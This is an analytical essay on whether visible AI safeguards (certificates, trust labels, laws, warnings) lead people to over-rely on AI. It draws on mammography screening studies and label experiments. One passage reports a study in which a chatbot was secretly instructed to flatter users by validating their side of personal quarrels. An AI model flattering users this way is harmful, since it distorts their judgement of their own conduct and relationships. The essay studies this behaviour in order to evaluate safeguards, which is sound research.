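# When visible AI safeguards encourage excessive reliance on AI systems

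## What visible safeguards do, and when reliance becomes excessive

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, write software and give legal and health advice, and they make mistakes in all of these jobs. Governments, standards bodies and companies try to limit the harm with laws, certificates, labels, audits and official reviews. People often know about these protections and may respond by using a system more often, giving it more important tasks or no longer checking its output. Economists have studied similar responses for decades, mostly in road safety, insurance and banking. The concern with AI is that reliance on a system may grow faster than its safety. A protection would then reduce harm less than its designers intended, and might even increase it.

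European breast cancer screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that one can catch what the other misses. In mid-2023, Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm gave one of the two readings to an AI system, Imaging Technology News (2024) reported. According to Healthcare in Europe, the hospital was short of breast radiologists and had first run a trial with 55,581 women to test whether software could do one of the readings.

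The German company Vara has obtained a series of CE marks, which show that a product meets the European Union's legal requirements, for software that reads mammograms with less and less human involvement. At first the software only assisted, and two radiologists still read each examination. A certificate of 15 October 2025 allowed it to serve as the independent second reader, a role that Vara (2025) argued many programmes cannot afford to staff. In September 2026 another certificate allowed it to close the cases it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. Vara says around 97% of screening images turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so the saving could be large. No programme has to adopt the new mode, and a monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if its figures move outside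 set limits.

A hospital that accepts such an offer checks less than it used to. Whether its reliance is excessive depends on how many cancers the software misses, how many of those a radiologist would have caught, and what the radiologists do with the hours they save.

### Reliance, checking and trust

A visible safeguard is a protection its audience knows about, such as a law, certificate, label, audit or government review. A filter that blocks dangerous outputs is also a safeguard, but it cannot make users less careful if they have never heard of it. Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, and it grows when people use the system more, for higher-stakes tasks or with less checking. Checking is any effort by a user or institution to find the system's errors before acting on its output, from a second reading to a trial like the one in Stockholm. Reliance is excessive when it exceeds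 what the system's actual safety justifies.

Reliance in this sense is something people do, whereas trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between overreliance and trust. A radiologist with a long queue may distrust the software but still follow it to save time, so a survey showing that a certificate raised trust does not show that it raised reliance. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking less often, because checking uses resources. This definition makes trust observable but also makes it a kind of reliance, so "trust" keeps its everyday meaning here.

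Deciding how much reliance a system's safety warrants requires a standard. One common definition, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, counts any adoption of a wrong output as overreliance. This works well enough for reviewing a single decision afterwards, but badly for judging a safeguard, because users cannot know in advance which outputs are wrong. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that errs once in a million uses will eventually accept a wrong one, but may still have chosen sensibly. It is better to judge a habit of reliance by its effects over many uses.

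### Three things a safeguard can change

A safeguard can change the actual risk, people's belief about the risk, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

A safeguard normally lowers the actual risk, but it can also raise it, even before users react to the safeguard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how firms that build a general-purpose AI system bargain over revenue with firms that adapt it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules that bind only the adapting firm can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both firms make it safer.

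When a safeguard is added, people's perception of the risk can change by as much as the actual risk, or by more or less. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reports a field test with 200 people of cigarette lighters with a child-resistant mechanism. People thought the new lighters were safer, and the study found no clear evidence that they overestimated the lighters' safety. A hospital that believes its software has improved because of a certificate may likewise be right.

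Third, visible safeguards can reduce what a hospital pays for a missed cancer without making one less likely. An insurer may agree to cover claims arising from a certified system, or a law may protect a hospital from liability if it followed a recognised standard.

Writers often confuse risk compensation with moral hazard. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century insurance, and Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace how economists narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. Their example is an owner who has no intention of burning down a building but skips an expensive fire protection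 system because the building is insured. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, warn against stretching the term to cases in which nobody else is shielding the risk-taker. Speeding up after fastening a seat belt, for example, is risk compensation because the driver still risks being hurt in a crash.

The difference affects which remedies work. Better information can correct an inflated belief, but it does little against moral hazard, because someone who knows the risk exactly still has reason to be careless with another party's money. Depositors with a state guarantee, for instance, have little reason to monitor their bank.

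### The argument in four premises

The claim that visible safeguards encourage excessive reliance on AI can now be put as an argument:

1. People notice the safeguard and think the system safer because of it.
2. They then rely on the system more, or check it less.
3. The system's actual safety rises by less than is needed to make up for this.
4. Nobody else corrects the gap.

If all four premises hold, the safeguard increases harm overall. A short version of this argument appears in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, a 2024 post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The post compares AI rules to early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor car. It argues that pedestrians who could count on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around fast traffic, and that AI rules may give the public the same false sense of security.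 The post states the first two premises clearly, but it relies on an analogy and includes no measurements of how pedestrians or AI users behaved.

Each premise can fail separately. The first fails if nobody reads the label or if the label alarms people. Jebari and colleagues describe the second possibility with sea walls, which might make people less careful about emissions but might instead remind them that the sea is rising. Experiments with AI labels test the first premise directly.

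The second premise holds only if behaviour has room to change. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* (2024) makes this point about AI developers, arguing that the response should be strong where fear of accidents keeps people well below the level of use they would otherwise choose, and weak where they are already going nearly as fast as they can. A clinic that already runs its software on every image cannot use it more often on those patients, but it can still check the software's output less.

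Child-resistant bottle caps are the classic case for the third premise. The United States required them for aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. *The Lulling Effect*, by the economist Kip Viscusi, states that the caps work as long as children's exposure to the drugs does not increase. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi reports no downward shift in poisonings from the products covered, and more poisonings from related products without the caps. Careless parents were only part of the explanation. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, which is a different failure from leaving them off out of a sense of safety.

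Vara's monitoring system is meant to make the fourth premise false. If detection gets worse at a site, the radiologists return, regardless of what the hospital believes about its certificate.

### How far reliance can grow

Whether the third premise holds is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose people use a system N times and each use causes an average harm h, so that total harm is N × h. A safeguard cuts the harm per use by a share s. In response, use grows by a share g. Total harm is now

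N × (1 + g) × h × (1 − s).

This exceeds the old total when (1 + g)(1 − s) is greater than 1, which is to say when

g > s / (1 − s).

A safeguard breaks even when increased use offsets its reduction in harm per use. If it cuts harm per use by 20%, 25% more use brings total harm back to its original level, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The increase needed to break even rises steeply with the strength of the safeguard. It is about 11% for a 10% cut, a doubling for a 50% cut, and a tenfold increase for a 90% cut. Extra use is therefore most likely to offset the benefit of weak safeguards, especially those that impress people.

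The s in the formula has to be the reduction users get in practice, which may differ from the figure in an earlier test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites in the British National Health Service ran Google's mammography system alongside normal care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the system's decision threshold needed resetting. A hospital that planned its staffing around the earlier results would have used the wrong value for s.

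### When people check less

A visible safeguard can lead people to check a system's output less, even if they use the system no more than before. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and its users catch 80% of the errors. The other 20% go uncaught, which is 1.0% of all cases. A safeguard then lowers the error rate to 4%, but it also reassures users, who now catch only 70% of errors. Uncaught errors rise to 4% × 30%, or 1.2% of all cases, a fifth more than before. Users would have to catch 75% of errors to keep the uncaught share at 1.0%.

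By the same test, the share of errors that users miss may grow by s/(1 − s), in this case by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. The better users were at checking to begin with, the fewer percentage points their catch rate can fall. Users who caught half of all errors could drop to 37.5% before a 20% improvement was used up, while users who caught 95% could drop only to 93.75%.

The effects of these changes also multiply. If the error rate falls by 20% while use grows by 10% and the share of errors that people miss grows by 15%, total harm is 0.8 × 1.1 × 1.15, or about 1.01 times its old level. Either increase alone would have left harm below its old level. If the system also moves to tasks where each error does more damage, total harm rises further.

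The main study behind Vara's certificates gives some idea of how much checking declines. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose images were read by at least one radiologist using Vara's software with 201,079 women whose images were read without it. Bunk is a co-founder of Vara. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. But normal images may simply be quicker to read, and the study could not time the radiologists who worked without the software.

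The cancers found in examinations that the software classed as "normal" are more informative. Radiologists found 20 in 154,891 such examinations when they used the software, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 in 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Less careful reading could explain this difference, but so could chance, given the few cases, or selection, since radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software.

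Even on the less favourable reading, the loss is small beside the gain. The software also alerted radiologists when they had passed an image it rated highly suspicious, and those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall detection was 17.6% higher with the software, and still 16.7% higher when Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the result as if nobody had looked at the tagged examinations. On these numbers a hospital could drop a lot of checking and stay within the break-even limit, but the recalculation is hypothetical. As The Next Web pointed out, the study tested software that supported two human readers, not the arrangement Vara can now sell, and cancers that software and radiologists both missed would come to light only in later years.

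Firmer evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which lax reading would make more common, were no more frequent with AI support (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000).

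Laboratory studies in the same review show that checking can fail when the software is wrong. In one, ten British readers went through 60 examinations chosen to include many AI errors. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI, so the share missed roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. If a certificate caused a decline of that size, the system would have to cut its errors by more than half to compensate. A study with ten readers and a test set selected for errors cannot show how often this happens in a clinic, but the drop from 80% to 70% in the example above is modest by comparison.

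### Harm per use, total harm and net benefit

The break-even test compares total harm but leaves out what people gain from using the system. Counting that gain can change the verdict on a safeguard.

If 1,000 uses of an AI system each have a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 1 in some common unit, total harm is 1,000 and the net benefit is 2,000. Suppose a safeguard then lowers the harm to 0.8 per use, and use grows by half. Total harm rises to 1,200, but the net benefit also rises, to 3,300. Most users would be pleased with this result, even though accident statistics would show more harm. The same reasoning applies to drivers who speed up because they wear seat belts, since going faster has advantages, as the climate economist Gernot Wagner notes in the book excerpt *Geoengineering*. It also applies when people give up precautions. In *A critical examination of the climate engineering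 moral hazard and risk compensation*, Reynolds argues that cutting back on one protection after gaining another can leave everyone better off.

That result depends on the extra uses being as valuable as the old ones. Suppose instead that each of the 500 extra uses brings a benefit of only 0.5. Each then does more harm than good, and the net benefit is 2,050. The safeguard was still worth having, because the net benefit was originally 2,000. But the additional reliance was excessive, because the safeguard would have produced 2,200 if use had not changed. A safeguard can thus encourage excessive reliance without backfiring, so critics who show excessive reliance have not shown that the safeguard backfired. Jebari and colleagues similarly argue that showing a climate measure creates moral hazard does not settle whether to adopt it, partly because a further measure may contain the side effect.

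Net benefit also doesn't show who gets what. A small model in Trammell's essay gives an extreme example. Others do an amount S of safety work, and an AI laboratory then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory gains C + k, where k measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory maximises this gain multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so it chooses C = S − k (or doesn't deploy, if S is smaller than k).

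With k = 0, C always equals S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 1/e, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers that chance from 61% to 47%. The laboratory's expected gain rises in both cases, but a catastrophe would also harm everyone else, who didn't choose to take the risk. Trammell picked the survival formula for simplicity and takes no position on how large the effect is for AI, so the model shows that the effect is possible, but not how likely it is.

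### Too little reliance

The four premises also rest on the assumption that people were not already relying on the system too little, though they may often be doing so. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 on its own 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct answers from the model or had prompted it badly, but they did not test either explanation. It is also unclear whether radiologists in the German screening study relied on the system too little. They rejected just over half of the 2,233 alerts they saw about suspicious images. Some of those rejections will have spared women a needless recall, but others may have been missed cancers, which can only be identified through later follow-up.

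Lawmakers also recognize this problem, and Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's purposes. Bashir and colleagues say such rules generally aim for an appropriate level of trust, so that users are not harmed by unsafe products and do not forgo useful ones out of misplaced distrust. When a certificate leads a wary hospital to use sound software, the increased reliance is part of what the law intended. Evidence that a certificate increases reliance therefore cannot count against the certificate until someone has compared the increase with how safe the software is.

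## Do labels, certificates and rules make people rely on AI more?

Researchers must show that a safeguard increases reliance before they can compare that increase with the safety the safeguard provides. They ask people how much they trust a system or whether they would use it, or they record what people do with it or how carefully they check its output. People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it, so stated trust is evidence only for the first premise, that a safeguard makes people think a system is safer. The second premise, that they then rely on it more, needs evidence about use and checking, which is scarcer.

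### Labels and stated trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss census in age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes AI system, such as a music recommender, and one high-stakes system, such as one that approves loans, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each. They then saw the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as certified. Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes system and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes one. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 points for high-stakes systems and 5 for low-stakes ones.

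Every participant saw the label, so there was no comparison group to show how much the ratings would have changed without it. Between the two rounds, participants also answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said it would. Saying yes may have led them to give higher ratings in the second round. In separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", but their concern is not evidence that it does.

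*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that showed a certification label for trustworthy AI to only some participants, so the others served as a comparison group. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used MyJob, a fictional AI system, to decide whom to interview. The label came with a short explanation of what it meant, and the second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements from an expert group of the European Commission. The third experiment used a sample that roughly represented the British population and compared high-stakes systems (MyJob and one for university admissions) with low-stakes ones that recommended music or television series.

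The researchers measured cognitive trust, which is belief in a system's competence and reliability, and affective trust, with items such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". They also asked whether people intended to use such systems. All answers were on 7-point scales, and the table shows how much higher they were among people who saw a label.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
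|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 (three groups) | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 (three groups) | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but their sizes vary widely. The simple label raised intention twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same story and recruited people through social media and direct messages. The largest and most representative sample produced the smallest effect on intention. In that sample, the average answer was 4.04 among people who saw the label and 3.40 among the others. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the label moved the average from mild reluctance to indifference.

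Even this may overstate how much a certificate adds. Everyone in the third experiment read that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and the comparison group then read that their system had not. The difference between the groups therefore includes both the gain from having the certificate and a possible loss from lacking it. Where few people have heard of a certificate, a system would lose nothing by lacking it, so the difference would reflect only the gain.

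De Almeida and colleagues found that the label's effect on trust or intention did not differ significantly between high and low stakes, whereas the Swiss survey found larger increases at high stakes. De Almeida's data don't rule out a difference of about half a point in intention. If the effect is the same at all stakes, that is a little worrying, because people have reason to expect more from a certificate before accepting a hiring decision than before accepting a playlist.

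These experiments support the first premise. They give weaker support to the second, partly because participants played job applicants, who do not act on MyJob's output. The employer acts on it and is the one who could check it. "Intention to use" here is therefore closer to willingness to be judged by the system. And because MyJob does not exist, it has no error rate, so the results cannot show whether the added trust was warranted.

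### When seals make no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a similar pre-registered online study, found that trust seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system. Seals raised trust only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood seals for mathematical verification the least.

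The exception may explain some of the disagreement. In the third MyJob experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts had checked the system, so they had a specific issuer to trust. A certificate from an unknown auditor might have much less effect. But people who trust a certifier may be trusting in general, and might respond well to any reassuring sign.

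Asking people to make a decision is a stronger test. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. For three of the four groups, the adviser was FinBot, an AI system that would invest the money on its own. The first group was told nothing about FinBot's quality. The second read that it had a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body Germans know from car safety tests. The third read that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input (for example, that a cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio). The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

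On average, people gave about €51,700 to the FinBot with no assurance, €54,500 to the certified one, €56,000 to the verified one and €59,700 to the human adviser. The FinBot averages rise in the expected order, but individual answers varied so much that gaps of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.54). Trust scores were slightly lower with assurance, at 3.06 out of 5 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, compared with 3.16 without assurance.

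The paper's subtitle nevertheless suggests, with a question mark, that verification is "decisive for investment behavior". The evidence for this is the median investment, which was €65,000 for the verified system and €50,000 for the other two. But answers bunched at round numbers, so a handful of people could move the median a long way, and a test based on the ranking of all the answers found no significant difference either (p = 0.42).

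The study could still have missed a real effect. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true difference between the verified and the unassured system could plausibly be anywhere from about −€3,000 to +€12,000. The observed investment was about 8% higher for the verified system, which by the break-even test would cancel a cut of just under 8% in the harm per euro invested. An increase at the top of the range, about 23%, would cancel a cut of 19%. Verification that removes half of a system's harmful errors would still clearly reduce total harm in either case, but a certificate based on a paperwork check might not.

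Two features of the experiment probably weakened any effect. The money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the assurance closely. The description of the certified FinBot also said that certification did not ensure that it functioned correctly, and few labels in shops include such a statement. If the statement stopped people from investing more, it was an easy and useful correction, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because no group saw the certificate without it.

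The one change was in how well people felt they understood FinBot. Those who read about the proof rated their understanding of how it worked at 3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for those who had no information about quality. They had learned that someone had proved the program correct, which is a fact about its reliability and explains little about how it picks investments.

An adviser's results affected its dependability ratings far more than assurances did. At the end of the experiment, half the participants learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Participants were told that market conditions were partly responsible. Even so, they rated the successful advisers 4.9 out of 7 for dependability and the unsuccessful ones 3.4, a gap many times larger than any between the certified, verified and unassured systems.

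### The trust tipping point

One proposed explanation for these mixed results is a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which a seal no longer raises trust. Shoppers might ignore a badge on a famous retailer's site, for instance, but take it as a reason to try a shop they had never heard of. According to Tausch and colleagues, Adam and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2020 study of website seals. Wischnewski and colleagues used it to explain why their AI seals had no general effect.

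The evidence from AI experiments only partly fits the idea of a tipping point. In the Swiss survey, trust rose more for the high-stakes systems, which people had trusted less to begin with. A tipping point would explain this, but ratings that start at 49 out of 100 also have more room to rise than ratings that start at 67. In the large British experiment, people who saw no label had less confidence in the competence of high-stakes systems than in that of low-stakes ones, yet the label helped both about equally. Trust in FinBot without assurance was barely above the middle of the scale, which should have left a certificate plenty of room to raise it. The tipping point for robo-advisers may be even lower, but if researchers locate it only after seeing the results, it can explain almost any seal that fails.

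If there is such a tipping point, whether it helps or harms depends on why people distrusted the system. Some people are wary of sound software because they know nothing about it, and a label that raises their trust corrects too little reliance. Other systems look untrustworthy because they are, and unless the certifier rejects them, a label would raise trust most where additional trust does the most damage. The tipping point therefore makes the quality of the certifier's tests more important.

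### Laws and comfort with AI

The evidence on laws comes mainly from opinion surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the British research institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% said that laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, up from 62% in the 2022/23 survey. Other protections scored nearly as well. For example, 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions.

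This result is about how comfortable people would feel, and is not a forecast that regulation will increase reliance. The survey covered uses such as facial recognition by the police and the assessment of welfare claims, in which most people take part only as the person whose face or claim the system processes. A law might make them feel better about these systems without changing anything they do. People are also poor at predicting how they would respond to a law that does not exist yet, and in this question they were not asked to imagine using an AI system more or checking it less.

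People can use AI more while becoming less comfortable with it. Concern rose for all six uses of AI covered in both of the institute's surveys. By the second survey, 40% of respondents had used a large language model, a technology that reached the wider public only after the first. This suggests that people will adopt a useful tool without waiting to feel comfortable about it, although an associate director of the institute argued that there will be "no greater barrier" to realising AI's potential than a lack of public trust.

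To test the effect of regulation directly, researchers would tell one randomly chosen group that a law covers a system and another that no law does, then record how much each group uses the system and how many of its errors they catch. The third MyJob experiment came close to this in one respect, because people who saw the label also read that its criteria came from an expert group of the European Commission. But everyone who saw the label read this, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the Commission's authority from that of the label.

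### Does trust reduce checking?

Much of the research on automation assumes that the more people trust a system, the less they check it.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a research summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. Before using it, people with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and described themselves as less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). These differences disappeared after use, when the system's actual reliability became the main influence on trust and vigilance. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this reduced their trust.

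When the AI system was unreliable, certification led people to follow its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, which is plausible and counts against the argument that certificates make people careless. But people who follow more advice of every kind will also follow more correct advice. To know whether the certificate reduced harm, we would have to compare this gain with any additional wrong advice that people accepted.

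*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent users of everyday chatbots, suggests that trust and checking may have little to do with each other. In the survey, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. People who generally trusted the chatbot's answers were about as likely to say this as people who did not (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). On this view, checking is a habit that people can keep up without distrusting the chatbot.

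The result is less reliable than it looks. Pyae measured each of the two quantities with a single question, and most of the participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which was still not statistically significant but was a shift in the direction that the traditional view predicts. People may also overstate how often they check. And a comparison between people doesn't show whether a certificate changes how often any one person checks. Cautious people and trusting people might check equally often, and each of them might still check less after seeing a certificate.

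*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, gives a less favorable picture. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Participants had to run the code through automatic tests before submitting it. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had planted a "silent" defect that made the code wrong but did not cause it to fail the tests.

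Participants missed the defect in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they found it. Time spent was a much better indicator of whether they had found the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time will have gone into repairing the code.

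A passed test is a small visible safeguard. Participants knew that the tests were partial, yet often submitted faulty code anyway. But everyone had the tests, so the experiment cannot show how many defects people would have caught without that reassurance. They may have submitted faulty code because they were in a hurry or lacked the skill. Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

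The agent's recent record seemed to matter too. In another third of the tasks, the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after such a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily change in a larger study, but it fits the researchers' earlier interviews with regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

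Relaxing after a run of good results is often sensible, since a good record is evidence of reliability, but errors that go unnoticed also look like good results. In the bacteria experiment, experience overrode the certificate, apparently because people could tell how well the system was doing. A programmer whose agent produces plausible code with hidden faults can't tell. The first impression from a certificate may then last much longer, and every undiscovered error will seem to confirm it.

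### Warnings and the influence of advice

A warning label is also a visible safeguard, but it is meant to reduce reliance. If lower trust made people rely less, warnings should have roughly the opposite effect of certificates.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who had had a quarrel or other awkward situation with someone they knew. Each discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, a form of flattery called sycophancy. One group saw no warning, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a added statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

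Simply stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morality (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11). People also thought it was less objective and were a little less inclined to use it again. Neither warning significantly changed how much people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

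The contrast is weaker in the data than the paper's title suggests. With the stronger warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. The confidence intervals extend to a fall of about 0.2, so the data do not rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had decided beforehand would be large enough to matter. The effects on trust were no larger than 0.18. The warnings seem to have changed opinions of the chatbot a little and the influence of its advice even less, possibly not at all.

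In the break-even formula, such a warning might reduce the number of uses, N, but barely change the harm per use, h. Lawmakers would be wrong to assume that warned users are protected. Ibrahim and colleagues write that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection". They point out that several legislative proposals favour only telling users that a chatbot is an AI, which had no effect in their experiment.

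It is uncertain how far this result applies to certificates. Flattery is especially hard to resist because it concerns the user's own conduct and people want it to be true. None of the warnings made participants feel less understood or validated by the chatbot. Clinicians reading scans have no comparable wish for the software to be right about a particular image. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a small rise or fall in trust changes behaviour by the same amount.

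More specific information may work better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with the help of an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and they knew nothing about its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Once they learned how effective it was, their performance recovered. A good adviser helped them whether or not they had this information.

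People relied too much on the poor adviser even though nobody had certified it, because they expected AI to be good at the task. This matters when judging a safeguard, because people who see no misleading certificate often still expect too much of AI. For them, a label with the true success rate would reduce reliance. A measured success rate at least shows how often the system succeeds, while a warning that a chatbot "may agree with you" leaves the reader to guess how often it does so and whether it is doing so now.

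### What happens to everything without a label

Labels also change how people see unlabelled systems. In the third MyJob experiment, every participant rated two systems. Some saw a label on one of them, and others saw no labels. One system was unlabelled for both groups. Participants who saw a label on the other system rated the unlabelled one lower, by 0.30 points for cognitive trust and 0.29 points for intention to use it. The difference in affective trust was not statistically significant.

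The wording probably helped, because each unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received a certification label, which real companies rarely advertise. Still, the direction makes sense, since a missing certificate is a bad sign if certifiers approve most of the safe systems that apply and few of the unsafe ones. It becomes misleading if the process is slow, because many safe systems will then be waiting for a decision. De Almeida and colleagues make the same point, and add that biased certification would cause similar problems.

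This spillover complicates the break-even test. Suppose two similar systems each have 500 uses, with an expected harm of 1 per use, for a total of 1,000. One then improves to earn a certificate, and its expected harm falls to 0.8 per use. If 200 uses move to it from the uncertified system, its use rises by 40%, to 700. A 20% improvement breaks even at a 25% increase in use, so harm from the certified system rises from 500 to 560. But harm from the other system falls from 500 to 300, which brings the total down to 860. Anyone who studied only the certified system would conclude that the safeguard had backfired, when it had moved people to a safer system.

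Warnings have the opposite effect on unlabelled things. Researchers first noticed this with fact-checks on social media. When some false posts carry a warning, people find the unmarked posts more believable because they assume those have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect". Some of the added belief is justified. If 20 out of 100 posts are false and fact-checkers mark 10 of those, then only 10 of the remaining 90 are false, and a reader can reasonably raise their confidence in an unmarked post from 80% to 89%. A reader who imagines that the checkers looked at every post will raise it too far.

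Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a related effect with labels that mark images as AI-generated, which EU law requires in many cases. They showed 1,354 people news posts that made true or false claims, with pictures made by people or by AI. As lawmakers hope, the labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with labelled AI images, but also less likely to believe true ones. The labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

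An AI label shows only how an image was made. A post that pairs a real photograph of an old flood with an invented story about a new one will correctly carry no label. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the story was true. The safeguard did not reduce the harm from posts like the flood example, so s in the break-even formula is zero, and even a slight increase in belief leaves people worse off than before. An assessment that counted only labelled images would miss this effect.

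## How much safety stands behind an AI certificate or review

The third premise is that a certificate raises safety too little to make up for the added reliance. Whether this is true depends on what the certifier requires and how well it checks. Even an accurate certificate can be of little value to the people who rely on it, because if it improves safety only slightly, a small rise in use is enough to cancel the gain.

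Certifiers can protect people in two ways. They can make companies fix their products before approval, or they can reject bad products, so that the approved ones are safer than the rest even though no product has changed. A scheme can succeed at one and fail at the other.

### How an accurate certificate can mislead

Many certificates cover a company's procedures and not its product. An auditor might confirm that a developer documents its tests, makes someone responsible for each risk and follows up complaints. These practices probably help, but a developer can follow all of them and still sell software that misses tumours. Such a certificate doesn't give a hospital the software's error rate, so the hospital can't work out how much of its own checking it can safely drop. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives an extreme case from the early web. TRUSTe,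 an organisation that issued privacy seals, at first required only that a website have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed.

A certificate may also cover only one property or use, while readers take it as a judgement of the whole product. Maxmoolah.com, a site that offered "free" gifts, had a TRUSTe seal. Testers who gave the site an email address received 485 messages a week. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on email, and Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on, so the site probably met the seal's requirements. The proof that FinBot never gives a cautious customer a risky portfolio is similarly limited, because it doesn't show whether FinBot picks good investments.

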